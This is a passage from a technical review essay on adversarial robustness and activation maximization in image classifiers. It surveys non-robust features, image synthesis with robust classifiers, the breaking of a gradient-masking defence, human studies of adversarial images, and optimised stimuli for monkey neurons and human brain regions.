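The formula keeps whatever is strong compared with the attacker's limit, and in this example the strong pixels form a cross by construction. Only experiments can show whether the strong patterns in photographs are also the ones people recognise. On handwritten digits they seem to be. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an attack by Mądry and colleagues on their robust digit classifier, with a generous ℓ2 limit. The attack removed part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, though some pixelated artefacts remained. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that changes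 computed on robust photo classifiers can even alter what people report seeing.

There is no agreed explanation of how this works in a deep network. *MAGIC* (2022) cites two proposals. One is that adversarial training makes the network learn higher-level features. The other, a conjecture, is that it keeps the network's gradients closer to the set of natural images.

### Learning from photographs with the wrong labels

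In the toy problem, the static that adversarial training discards is useful evidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the same is true of photographs. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. For images x from two classes, with labels y of +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful on real images, but an attacker can reverse it.

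To test whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Choose a target class for each training photograph.
3. Alter the photograph slightly so that the classifier assigns it to the target class.
4. Store the altered photograph under the target label, although people still see the original object.
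5. Train a new network on these pairs, and test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The training set had two versions. In the random version, a dog might get any label as its target. In the fixed version, every class had one assigned target, so all dogs might get the label "cat". The fixed version is the harder test, because a network that learned what dogs look like from this set would call real dogs cats. The table gives the accuracy on real test photographs. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's animals into nine broad classes.

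| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new networks could only have learned to do better than that from the small changes, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, concludes that such patterns are not just accidents of one training set. It suggests that we may miss them because our eyesight is less acute, or because we can't take in fine detail spread over a whole image.

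In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features instead. They rebuilt each training image by starting from an unrelated photograph and adjusting it until a robust network's last internal layer responded as it did to the original. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on these images had good accuracy and substantial resistance to attack. When they rebuilt the images with an ordinary network, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance. Changing the training images can therefore make a network more robust, even with the same training method.

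Other researchers published objections, and Ilyas and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. Gabriel Goh suspected that the small changes included a trace of the target's robust features. He measured this leakage in the random version and found that it could produce some accuracy on its own. Ilyas and colleagues accept the finding but call the amount small. Leakage is a weaker explanation for the fixed version, where the visible object in each picture consistently points to the wrong class.

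Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others, and showed that a new network can't learn a good classifier from them. Some adversarial examples therefore contain no useful features. Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never claimed non-robust features were the only cause of adversarial examples. They also think his result supports their explanation that many adversarial examples fool several networks because the networks have learned the same fragile patterns. To test this, they trained five network designs on the mislabelled set. The designs that learned more from it were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made on the original network.

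Goh also objects to the definition, because a useful robust pattern combined with a useless fragile one can count as a useful non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues concede this, but point out that a network trained on such combinations would not have learned to label real photographs, so their experiments support a stronger claim than the definition expresses. They seem right, but they still lack a precise definition of what the networks learned. The debate over causes has continued. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation in its title.

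Given this result, some of the apparent noise in maximal-stimulus images may consist of patterns that help classify real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also warn that explanation methods with built-in priors hide features that ordinary networks use. However, their experiments used slightly altered photographs. An unconstrained search for a maximal-stimulus image moves much further from the data, so the noise it produces may contain far fewer useful patterns.

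### Generating images with one classifier

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used an adversarially trained classifier to generate images of a given class. They trained the classifier, a ResNet-50, on ImageNet to resist image changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 3.

1. Fit a multivariate bell curve to the training photographs of the class, after shrinking them to a quarter of their width and height.
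2. Draw a random sample from it and enlarge the sample to 224 by 224 pixels. This gives a blurry starting image with roughly the colours and layout of the class.
3. Take 60 gradient steps that lower the loss for the class label, and keep the image within a distance of 40 from where it started.

The search uses no smoothness penalty and no second network. It goes a distance of 40, more than 13 times the distance of 3 used for the attacks in training. A distance of 40 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 0.10 on a scale of 0 to 1, while a distance of 3 is equivalent to changing each by less than 0.01. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*.

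The results include recognisable animals, objects and scenes, and images of the same class differ from one another. The starting image helps somewhat, because it already contains the average colours of the class and the way they vary together, but it isn't essential. The same kind of search turned photographs of one animal into images of another, and hand-drawn sketches into realistic-looking animals.

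The robust ResNet-50 was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 57.4% for Nguyen and colleagues' copy of AlexNet. Its images were still much more recognisable, so adversarial training must have changed something that accuracy does not measure.

Santurkar and colleagues compared their images with those of BigGAN, then a leading image generator. Their main measure was the Inception Score, for which a separate classifier labels the generated images. The score is

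exp( E [ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] ),

where p(y|x) is the distribution of labels for one image, p(y) is the average distribution over all the images, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is high if the classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many labels. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN and 331.9 for real training images. The two sets of generated images had slightly different sizes, which also affects the score. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier did worse than BigGAN, with 7.5 to 9.2.

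A high Inception Score is weak evidence of realism here, because the search maximises one classifier's confidence and the score measures another's. Santurkar and colleagues describe their images as essentially adversarial examples, which often fool several networks, and expect this to raise the score. The Fréchet Inception Distance is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares the statistics of a network's internal features on generated and real images. On that measure, where lower is better, the robust classifier's ImageNet images scored 36.0 and BigGAN's scored 7.4. The robust classifier's images are recognisable, but they resemble a sample of real photographs much less than BigGAN's do.

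A robust classifier can also learn misleading associations. When Santurkar and colleagues trained one to tell horses from zebras under an ℓ∞ limit, it appeared to associate horses with blue sky. Using it to turn an image of a zebra into a horse didn't produce a plausible horse. Adversarial training doesn't discourage a classifier from relying on blue sky, because a small perturbation can't remove such a large, visible pattern.

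Later work has combined robust classifiers with stronger image priors. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses a robust classifier to steer a diffusion model and reports better images than with an ordinary classifier.

### Far from the photographs

Adversarial training corrects the network only in small regions around real images. In the toy problem, training on attacked images with the usual loss gives each pixel in the cross a weight of 0.2. An average class A picture has log-odds of 4, or 98% confidence, while a cross at full contrast, with pixel values of 3, has log-odds of 60. The classifier also ignores the other 9,900 pixels, so its confidence in that cross would be the same on any background.

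Training against larger attacks does not solve this, because adversarial training assumes that every altered picture still deserves its original label, which is reasonable only for small changes. Mądry and colleagues note that on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover the original label.

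Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, trained networks in both regions at once. Their method, RATIO, minimises

A classifier can be trained to resist small perturbations to both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images by minimizing E_in [ max over ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε_i of L(y, z) ] + λ · E_out [ max over ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε_o of L(even split, z) ]. The first term is the average loss on in-distribution images, where each image x with label y is replaced by the image z within distance ε_i that gives the highest loss. The second term does the same for out-of-distribution images within distance ε_o, but its target is an even split of probability across the classes. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts.

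The first term is ordinary adversarial training on labelled images. The second is nearly the same as Hein and colleagues' ACET method, except that the search for confident labels starts from unrelated photographs instead of blurred noise. For CIFAR-10, these photographs came from a collection of 80 million small web images.

The table compares four kinds of training on CIFAR-10. The adversarial training and RATIO columns both use ε_i = 0.25. The last row gives the chance that the classifier is more confident on a CIFAR-10 photograph than on an unfamiliar image, after a search has changed the unfamiliar image by a distance of at most 1 to raise the classifier's confidence as far as it can.

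| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial training | ACET | RATIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on photographs | 96.2% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Accuracy under attack (ℓ2 limit 0.5) | 0.0% | 65.0% | 52.3% | 70.5% |
| Average confidence on unfamiliar images | 62.0% | 55.2% | 39.1% | 33.9% |
| Familiar image ranked above an altered unfamiliar one | 1.6% | 42.0% | 81.9% | 84.3% |

Adversarial training made the network far more resistant to small perturbations of photographs but hardly less confident about unfamiliar images. On house numbers, a network trained with a limit of 0.5 was even more confident about unfamiliar images than an ordinary one (67.1% versus 61.5%). RATIO did better on both kinds of image. Surprisingly, training on unrelated images also made it more resistant to perturbations of CIFAR-10 photographs, which Augustin and colleagues attribute to the larger number of images the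 network had seen.

Augustin and colleagues also briefly ran activation maximization starting from unrelated images. Features of the target class appeared with both the adversarially trained network and the RATIO network, but the adversarially trained network was already highly confident before strong features appeared. The RATIO network usually became highly confident only once they were visible. The researchers also tested JEM-0, a network trained as both a classifier and a generative model. Its designers had reported that this kind of model does not confidently classify nonsensical images. Augustin and colleagues could not confirm this, and JEM-0's average confidence on unfamiliar images was 69.7%, higher than the ordinary network's.

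RATIO narrows but doesn't close the gap between accuracy and behaviour far from the data. On the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 74.4%, and the ranking test in the table's last row gave 54.5%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The CIFAR-10 examples that Augustin and colleagues show stay within a distance of 3 from the starting image, so they don't show what an unlimited search from static would find. Hein and colleagues' theorem about confidence far from the data still applies to ReLU networks trained this way. Augustin and colleagues describe a provable version of their method as an open problem.

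### Recognisable images from a fragile network

Robust classifiers tend to give recognisable images, but recognisable images are not reliable evidence of robustness. Inferring robustness from them was a mistake in the case of *Ensemble everything everywhere*, by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, which proposed a defence that did not need adversarial training. The network receives several copies of each picture, each shrunk to a different resolution, given added noise and enlarged again. Small classifiers attached to different layers each produce a full set of logits, and a rule called CrossMax combines them. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers. Finally, it takes the third-highest remaining score for each class, so a single layer with an extreme score can't decide the result.

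Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. An unconstrained search from a blank image towards "cat" also produced cat-like features. This seemed to show that gradient-based search still worked despite the defence and that the network relied on features people recognise.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the defense's apparent robustness came mostly from gradient masking. This happens when the slope of the loss does not point towards the nearest adversarial example, so a gradient attack fails even though such examples exist. Here, the random noise and CrossMax made the loss extremely jagged. When Zhang and colleagues ran the original attack on a modified network built so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, it found one for only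 60% of the images.

They trained their own copies of the defence with the released code. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, left the CIFAR-10 copy with 61.8% accuracy. PGD with 500 steps reduced this to 54.0%. The largest drop, to 32.6%, came from attacking a version of the network that simply averaged the layers' logits, then testing the resulting images on the real one. Averaging the gradient over many random draws of the noise lowered accuracy to 27.5%, and further adjustments lowered it to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, the same sequence of attacks took accuracy from 47.9% to 13.8%.

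A bug in the first version of this evaluation allowed changes up to ten times larger than the limit. Fort discovered the bug, and the later version corrects it. The corrected tests used only 100 images per dataset. They also covered only models without adversarial training, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released their larger models or the ones that combined both methods. Still, the fall from 62% to 11% is much too large to be sampling error.

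The network did produce recognisable, cat-like images in a free search, but it failed badly when the search stayed near a photograph. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, which also combined interpretable changes with low robustness. They still consider the multi-resolution idea useful for visualization, and Fort later used it for Direct Ascent Synthesis.

### The cost in accuracy

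Robust classifiers have improved a great deal since 2017 but still make many more mistakes than the best ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, with classifiers trained in the ordinary way. The table gives the most robust model on each benchmark. The last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy robust models lose on average on unaltered images, compared with ordinary networks of exactly the same design. This average includes every robust model for which such a network had a published figure.

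| Benchmark and attack limit | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary classifier | Average loss, same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 |

All four top models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after adversarial training. Even with the small perturbations the benchmark allows, an attack can turn a correct label into a wrong one on about 17% of ImageNet photographs, the difference between accuracy without and with the attack.

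The comparison with the best ordinary classifier overstates how much ordinary accuracy is lost by making a classifier robust, because that classifier usually has a different design. The figures for networks of the same design give a fairer comparison, but Bunzel took many of them from published papers and did not retrain the networks under matched conditions. The newest model in the ranking dated from 2024, so better ones may exist. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes a modest loss of ordinary accuracy as a common trade-off.

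Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when part of the useful evidence is fragile, as in the toy problem, but this is not the case for every dataset. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial problem that has a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust solution. Adversarial training finds that solution, while ordinary training finds one that is accurate but fragile. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap on photographs comes from the images themselves and how much from the limits of current training.

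## How people and animal brains respond to such images

Most claims that an image is recognisable or meaningless rest on the impressions of the researchers who made the image. Psychologists have tested such impressions on hundreds of volunteers, and neuroscientists have searched for the images that most strongly activate neurons in living brains. Their results help to show whether only artificial networks respond most strongly to strange images.

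### Guessing the network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked whether people can work out which label a network gave to an image that had fooled it. They ran eight experiments online with 1,800 people. In seven of the experiments, they described a machine that looks at pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked people to guess its answer.

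Four of the experiments used 48 of the CPPN patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved on AlexNet. In the first, people chose between AlexNet's label for a pattern and a random label from the other 47. This test is easy because colour alone makes a golden blob look more like a bagel than a pinwheel. In the second, the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, which was "pretzel" for the bagel pattern. The third offered all 48 labels. The fourth also offered all 48, but asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine.

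In another experiment, which used eight static-like images from the direct encoding, people saw a label with five photographs of the class and picked the static image that matched it. In others, people guessed a network's answer for handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and rendered objects with a misleading texture, such as an orange that the network labelled a power drill.

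Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people did better than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data to find how often, on average, people's answers matched the network's. The table gives both measures.

| Images and task | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
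| CPPN patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| CPPN patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| CPPN patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| CPPN patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight images to choose from | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine options | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
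| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures give very different impressions of the experiments with 48 labels. Picking labels at random matches the network on one image out of 48 on average, so two matches were enough to count as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. None of the 335 people in these two experiments agreed with AlexNet on even half of the images. The counts show that agreement was not just luck, which Dujmović and colleagues accept, but the counts are a poor measure of how strong it was.

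Agreement also varied greatly between images. One pattern looks like a chain-link fence, and many people labelled it correctly. For 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was at or below chance, and for at least three quarters of them the most popular answer was not AlexNet's. But AlexNet's label ranked ninth or tenth on average among people's choices, whereas a random label would rank about 24th. People could apparently rule out many labels without identifying the right one.

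### Harder alternatives and different images

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments. In the first, people saw ten of the CPPN patterns with four labels each. When the researchers picked the three wrong labels at random from the set of 48, people chose AlexNet's label 49.8% of the time. When the researchers picked wrong labels that shared a visible feature with the image, this fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For a glowing orange curve that AlexNet called a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. AlexNet had been more than 99% confident in its label with all of these alternatives available.

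Hand-picked alternatives could also lower agreement on a blurry photograph, so the drop doesn't mean that people saw nothing relevant. They saw an orange curve, which fits several labels, whereas the network was confident in just one of them. Random alternatives make agreement look too strong. The experiments with all 48 labels avoid the opposite error, which hand-picked alternatives may introduce, and their 10% agreement is probably the most informative single figure for CPPN patterns.

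The choice of image affected people's accuracy as much as the choice of labels. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked volunteers which one looked most and which looked least like the named object. Other people then chose the correct label much more often than chance for the best images and less often than chance for the worst, although AlexNet was equally confident in both. Some difference was inevitable, since volunteers had selected the images for it. But if AlexNet had a human-like representation of a penguin, people should have labeled even its least convincing penguin correctly more often than chance.

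Dujmović and colleagues used gradient ascent instead of evolution, changing random pixels until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99% confident in the target class. People saw three of the resulting images beside five photographs of the target and chose which of the three contained the object. Their agreement with the network was at chance, and no single image did significantly better. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with static, agreement was 29%, against 12.5% by chance. Their static came from the evolutionary search, and they noticed that a close look often reveals a small object near the centre. The evolved images seem to contain something visible that the gradient-made images lack.

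Dujmović and colleagues also selected 20 evolved images to which at least nine of ten different networks gave the same label, with a median confidence of 93%. When people chose between that label and hand-picked alternatives, they picked it slightly less often than chance, and they agreed with one another more than with the networks. So even when many networks give an image the same label, people may not associate the image with that label.

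The two groups explain people's failures differently. Zhou and Firestone point out that some adversarial changes are too faint for the eye to see, or even for a computer screen to display, so failing to see them may be little evidence of how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same evolutionary method produced some images on which people and networks agreed well and others on which they didn't agree at all, and that there is no reason to think only the second kind depends on invisible detail. Networks also make mistakes when an object has an unusual colour or pose, which people can see clearly.

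Zhou and Firestone did not claim that people spontaneously recognised the images. They distinguish between looking *like* a bagel and looking as if it *is* a bagel, which a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot express. This reasonably explains why AlexNet chooses "bagel" for a golden blob, but not why it is 99% confident. Zhou and Firestone suggest that applying a softmax to many people's votes could also produce high confidence. However, Dujmović and colleagues found that people's votes were spread fairly evenly over the labels for most patterns, so only a formula that greatly exaggerated small differences would turn them into near certainty.

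### Strange images with ordinary scores

These images all have unusually high scores, but a picture with an ordinary score can also look strange, as Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same because they cause the same response at some stage of the visual system. A model metamer is an image that gives a network the same activations as a particular photograph at a chosen layer.

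1. Run the network on the photograph and store the activations at the chosen layer.
2. Run the network on an image of white noise and measure how far its activations are from the stored ones.
3. Use backpropagation to change the pixels so that the difference shrinks, and repeat.
4. Accept the result only if the activations match far better than those of two random images and the network gives the same label as before.

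Each layer's output depends only on the layer before it, so if two images closely match at one layer, they also closely match at all later layers, including the logits. The metamer of a cat photograph therefore gets about the same "cat" score as the photograph.

Such a match can require very little in the toy classifier for classes A and B. An otherwise flat grey picture in which only 167 of the 10,000 pixels follow the hidden pattern at full contrast has log-odds of 50, the same as an average picture from class A, though the two pictures have nothing else in common.

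Feather and colleagues made metamers for ten ImageNet-style object recognition networks and asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers tend to resemble the original photograph. People recognised fewer of those from later layers, and their accuracy was close to chance for the last layers, where many of the images resembled noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained to rely more on shape by altering the textures in their training images. Late-layer metamers from two networks that recognise spoken words sounded like noise, and few people could identify the words.

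Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise in all the vision networks that Feather and colleagues tried, but training with random changes of the same size did not. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search also made an ordinary network's metamers easier to recognise, though less so than adversarial training did. Even with adversarial training, late-layer metamers remained much harder to recognise than photographs. People can score well above chance with 16 options even when an image is badly distorted.

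How well a network resisted attack did not reliably predict how recognisable its metamers were. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the two was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were equally resistant to attack. One filtered out fine detail before shrinking its internal images, and the other began with a stage modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. The first had much more recognisable metamers.

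Other networks often failed to recognise these images too, and their accuracy predicted people's accuracy well. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore. An unrecognisable metamer is therefore partly a product of the particular network it was made from, like the fine detail in fooling images that doesn't transfer to other networks.

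Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, complicate the advantage of robust networks. They started with a class output's preferred image and searched for images as different from it as possible that kept the output's activation close to its original value. The search could measure difference in the pixels or in one of the network's internal layers. It used a generator trained on natural pictures, so its images were less able to become noise than the metamers were.

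Twenty-five people then sorted the images into 12 categories. When the search measured difference in deeper layers, people found images from a robust ResNet-50 harder to recognise and those from an ordinary ResNet-50 easier, so the robust network's advantage was smaller. Adversarial training seems to make a network respond more like a human to changes in pixels, but not necessarily to the changes in texture and pose that the deeper searches produced.

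### Changes that alter what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used robust classifiers to change what people see in a photograph. They used nine animal categories, including dogs, birds and crabs. For each photograph, a ResNet-50 computed one change away from the correct category and one towards each of the other eight. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three adversarially trained at ℓ2 limits of 1, 3 and 10.

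The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of the nine categories. Gaziv and colleagues corrected the results for each person's rate of random answers, which they estimated from simple trials with circles and triangles.

The main results are for image changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 30, less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. A change of length 30 is equivalent to shifting every pixel value by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 20 of the usual 255 steps, so it can be plainly visible. Random changes of this size hardly affect what people recognise.

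When pictures were changed using the classifier trained at a limit of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. Changes made using the ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect. When the search targeted a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, worked no better than leaving the picture unchanged.

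The effect changed little between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on an unusually brief glimpse. Earlier evidence was much weaker. Dujmović and colleagues describe an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which adversarial pictures appeared for about 70 milliseconds and people's accuracy fell by less than 10%. According to Zhou and Firestone, the method used to make those pictures also included a model of the human retina, whereas Gaziv and colleagues' method used no human data. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also report that adversarial images influence people.

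People were still less sensitive than the networks. The changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second robust ResNet-50. Adversarial training with a higher limit did not close this gap. Changes computed using a network trained with a limit of 10 disrupted people's answers less than those computed using a network trained with a limit of 3.

Gaziv and colleagues also started some searches from random noise, which is close to activation maximization with a cap on distance. People chose the target category for 70% of these images. This is much better evidence that a robust classifier's images are recognisable than the impressions of the researchers who made them. However, people chose from only nine options, and for some categories the images were often unconvincing.

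Gaziv and colleagues call these changes "wormholes" between perceptions and describe them as undetected flaws in human vision. But people's answers may not be mistakes. If a change adds a cat's eyes and ears to a picture of a dog, "cat" may be a reasonable description of the new picture. The surprise would then be how little a picture has to change to show a different animal. The experiment can't distinguish between these interpretations, because it counted any answer that differed from the original photograph's label as an error.

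### Finding the image a neuron prefers

Researchers can't compute a gradient through the brain, so they have to search for the image that most activates a neuron using only the neuron's responses. *Gradient-free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) describes XDream, a closed-loop method for this search that Ponce and colleagues used on the visual cortex of macaque monkeys.

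1. A generator trained on ImageNet photographs turns a set of random codes into pictures.
2. The monkey views the pictures while an electrode records how strongly the neuron fires for each.
3. A genetic algorithm uses these responses to produce new codes from the more successful ones.
4. The generator turns the new codes into pictures, and the cycle repeats.

Xiao and Kreiman report that these pictures drove the monkeys' neurons more strongly than a large set of natural images did. To study the method in detail, they replaced the neurons with units in artificial networks. Each of these searches took 500 rounds of 20 pictures, or 10,000 in all. For one output unit of CaffeNet, the activation reached 72.42, while the highest activation from any of 1,431,167 ImageNet photographs was 40.55. For the vast majority of units, the search produced a higher activation than any of the photographs did.

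Such a thorough comparison is impossible with a living neuron. Xiao and Kreiman note that experiments usually show between 100 and 10,000 pictures, because it is hard to record from the same cell long enough to show more. In their tests on network units, the strongest response to a sample of that size was well below the strongest response to all of ImageNet. A synthetic picture can therefore excite a monkey's neuron more than every photograph shown in the experiment, but no more than some photograph the monkey never saw.

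The generator also influences what the search finds, as it does in searches on classifiers. When Xiao and Kreiman replaced it with raw pixels, the method worked poorly on most layers and matched the generators only on an early one. Even with the generator, the results were not always realistic. The best photograph for CaffeNet's loudspeaker output showed a loudspeaker, but the optimised image only had features resembling one.

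Researchers can instead build a model of the neuron and search that. They first record the neuron's responses to many pictures and train a network to predict them. They can then run gradient ascent on the model and show the resulting images to the animal. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did this in 2019 for macaque V4, a region that responds to shapes, textures and colours. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) reports that these images drove the neurons there. Walker and colleagues used a similar method for the primary visual cortex of mice.

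Gradient ascent on a model needs far fewer recordings than a long closed-loop search, but it can also exploit the model's mistakes. Tausani and colleagues point out that such methods are only as good as the model's match to the real neuron. Experimenters therefore need to show the images to the animal. If the neuron responds less strongly than the model predicted, the model was wrong about that image.

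### Images that suppress a neuron

Newer work on V4 suggests that understanding a neuron requires knowing which images it responds to least, as well as which it responds to most. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) recorded from V4 while a monkey looked at natural images, and trained a model of each neuron. They ran the models on 500,000 natural images and kept the ten with the highest predicted response and the ten with the lowest. In a later session, they showed the monkey these images alongside hundreds of random ones.

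The predictions held up well. A typical neuron responded more strongly to its preferred images than to about 98.5% of the random images, and it responded more strongly to its "anti-preferred" images than to only 5.5% of them. The anti-preferred images also reduced firing below its level for a blank grey screen and were often as vivid as the preferred ones.

Gondur and colleagues compared the shape of these responses with those of ResNet-50 using skewness, which is near 0 when responses extend about equally far on both sides of the average and near 2 when they have one long upper tail. The median was 0.87 for 219 V4 neurons and 2.06 for units in a middle layer of ResNet-50, whose late layers reached 4.43. A typical deep unit in ResNet-50 responds strongly to a few images and about equally to the rest, partly because ReLU turns negative values into zero. Searching only for the maximum would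 therefore miss less about such a unit than about a V4 neuron.

Gondur and colleagues used gradient ascent to create preferred and anti-preferred images for their model neurons, but they tested the model's predictions experimentally with natural images. The experiment confirmed which natural images a V4 neuron prefers, but it did not test whether synthetic images can drive the neuron more strongly than natural ones.

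### Images for regions of the human brain

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, so Shinkle and Lescroart used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel in this study was about 3 millimetres across and contained a great many neurons. Using recordings from six people who had watched two hours of film clips, they fitted a weighted sum of about 78,000 features from the classifier Inception V3 to predict each voxel's response.

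They then used gradient ascent to find images for five visual regions, including ones that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. The search adjusted waves instead of pixels. It also subtracted the features that the five regions had in common, to find images that would drive one region more than the others. The images for the face region contained recognisable parts of faces, and those for the scene region looked like scenes.

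Shinkle and Lescroart showed the images to two people in a scanner. In each person, four of the five regions responded more strongly to images made for them than to images made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person but only in the face region for the other. The researchers also made images from the average of four people's models and showed them to four other people. Regions again responded more strongly to their own images, with significant differences in the face region, the body region and an early visual area.

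These results show that the images can selectively drive parts of the human brain. But they were compared with synthetic images made for other regions, not with natural images, so a photograph of a face might have driven the face region just as well.

### Images tested only on a model of the brain

The evidence is weaker when researchers optimise an image on a model of the brain and never show it to anyone. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) did this for seven brain regions. TRIBE v2 is a network that predicts fMRI responses across the human cortex. They gave it features from V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, and used gradient ascent to find still images with a high predicted response in each region.

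Nearby regions in the model tend to respond together, so searching only for the highest response in one region activated several at once. The researchers therefore maximised the average response in the target region minus the average in the rest of the cortex, with a small penalty on the strength of the waves that make up the image. They ran the search five times for each region.

All five images for the face region contained facial features. The images for early visual areas had small edges and swirls, and those for later areas had larger curves. For a region that responds to motion, the search produced streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, although it could only change a still image. For a region that responds to places, it produced parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent were reluctant to interpret.

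The predicted response of the face region to the best optimised image was 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a drawing of one and −0.020 for random noise. Bladon and Bent describe the optimised image as about four times as strong as the photograph. That ratio depends on the scale's zero point, which is roughly the average response to the films used in training. Measured from the response to noise, the ratio is 3.6. They also tested only one photograph, so the result doesn't show that the image would produce a stronger response than faces in general.

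The clearest face that Bladon and Bent obtained had a lower predicted response than their highest-scoring image. Adding colour raised the prediction slightly, from 0.339 to 0.343, but covered the face with fine, tinted texture. They attribute this to the extra freedom that colour gives the search, and recommend choosing representative images by eye instead of by score. Choosing by eye gives images that are easier to interpret, but a researcher who knows that the region responds to faces may then pick the one that best fits that expectation.

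Bladon and Bent cite experiments by Bashivan's and Walker's teams as earlier cases in which optimised patterns drew stronger responses than any natural image. Those experiments, however, recorded from animals. For TRIBE v2, the extra response could come from a real preference in the face region or from an error in either of the two networks. Bladon and Bent acknowledge this and suggest showing the images to people in future work.

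### From a neuron's response to a person's judgement

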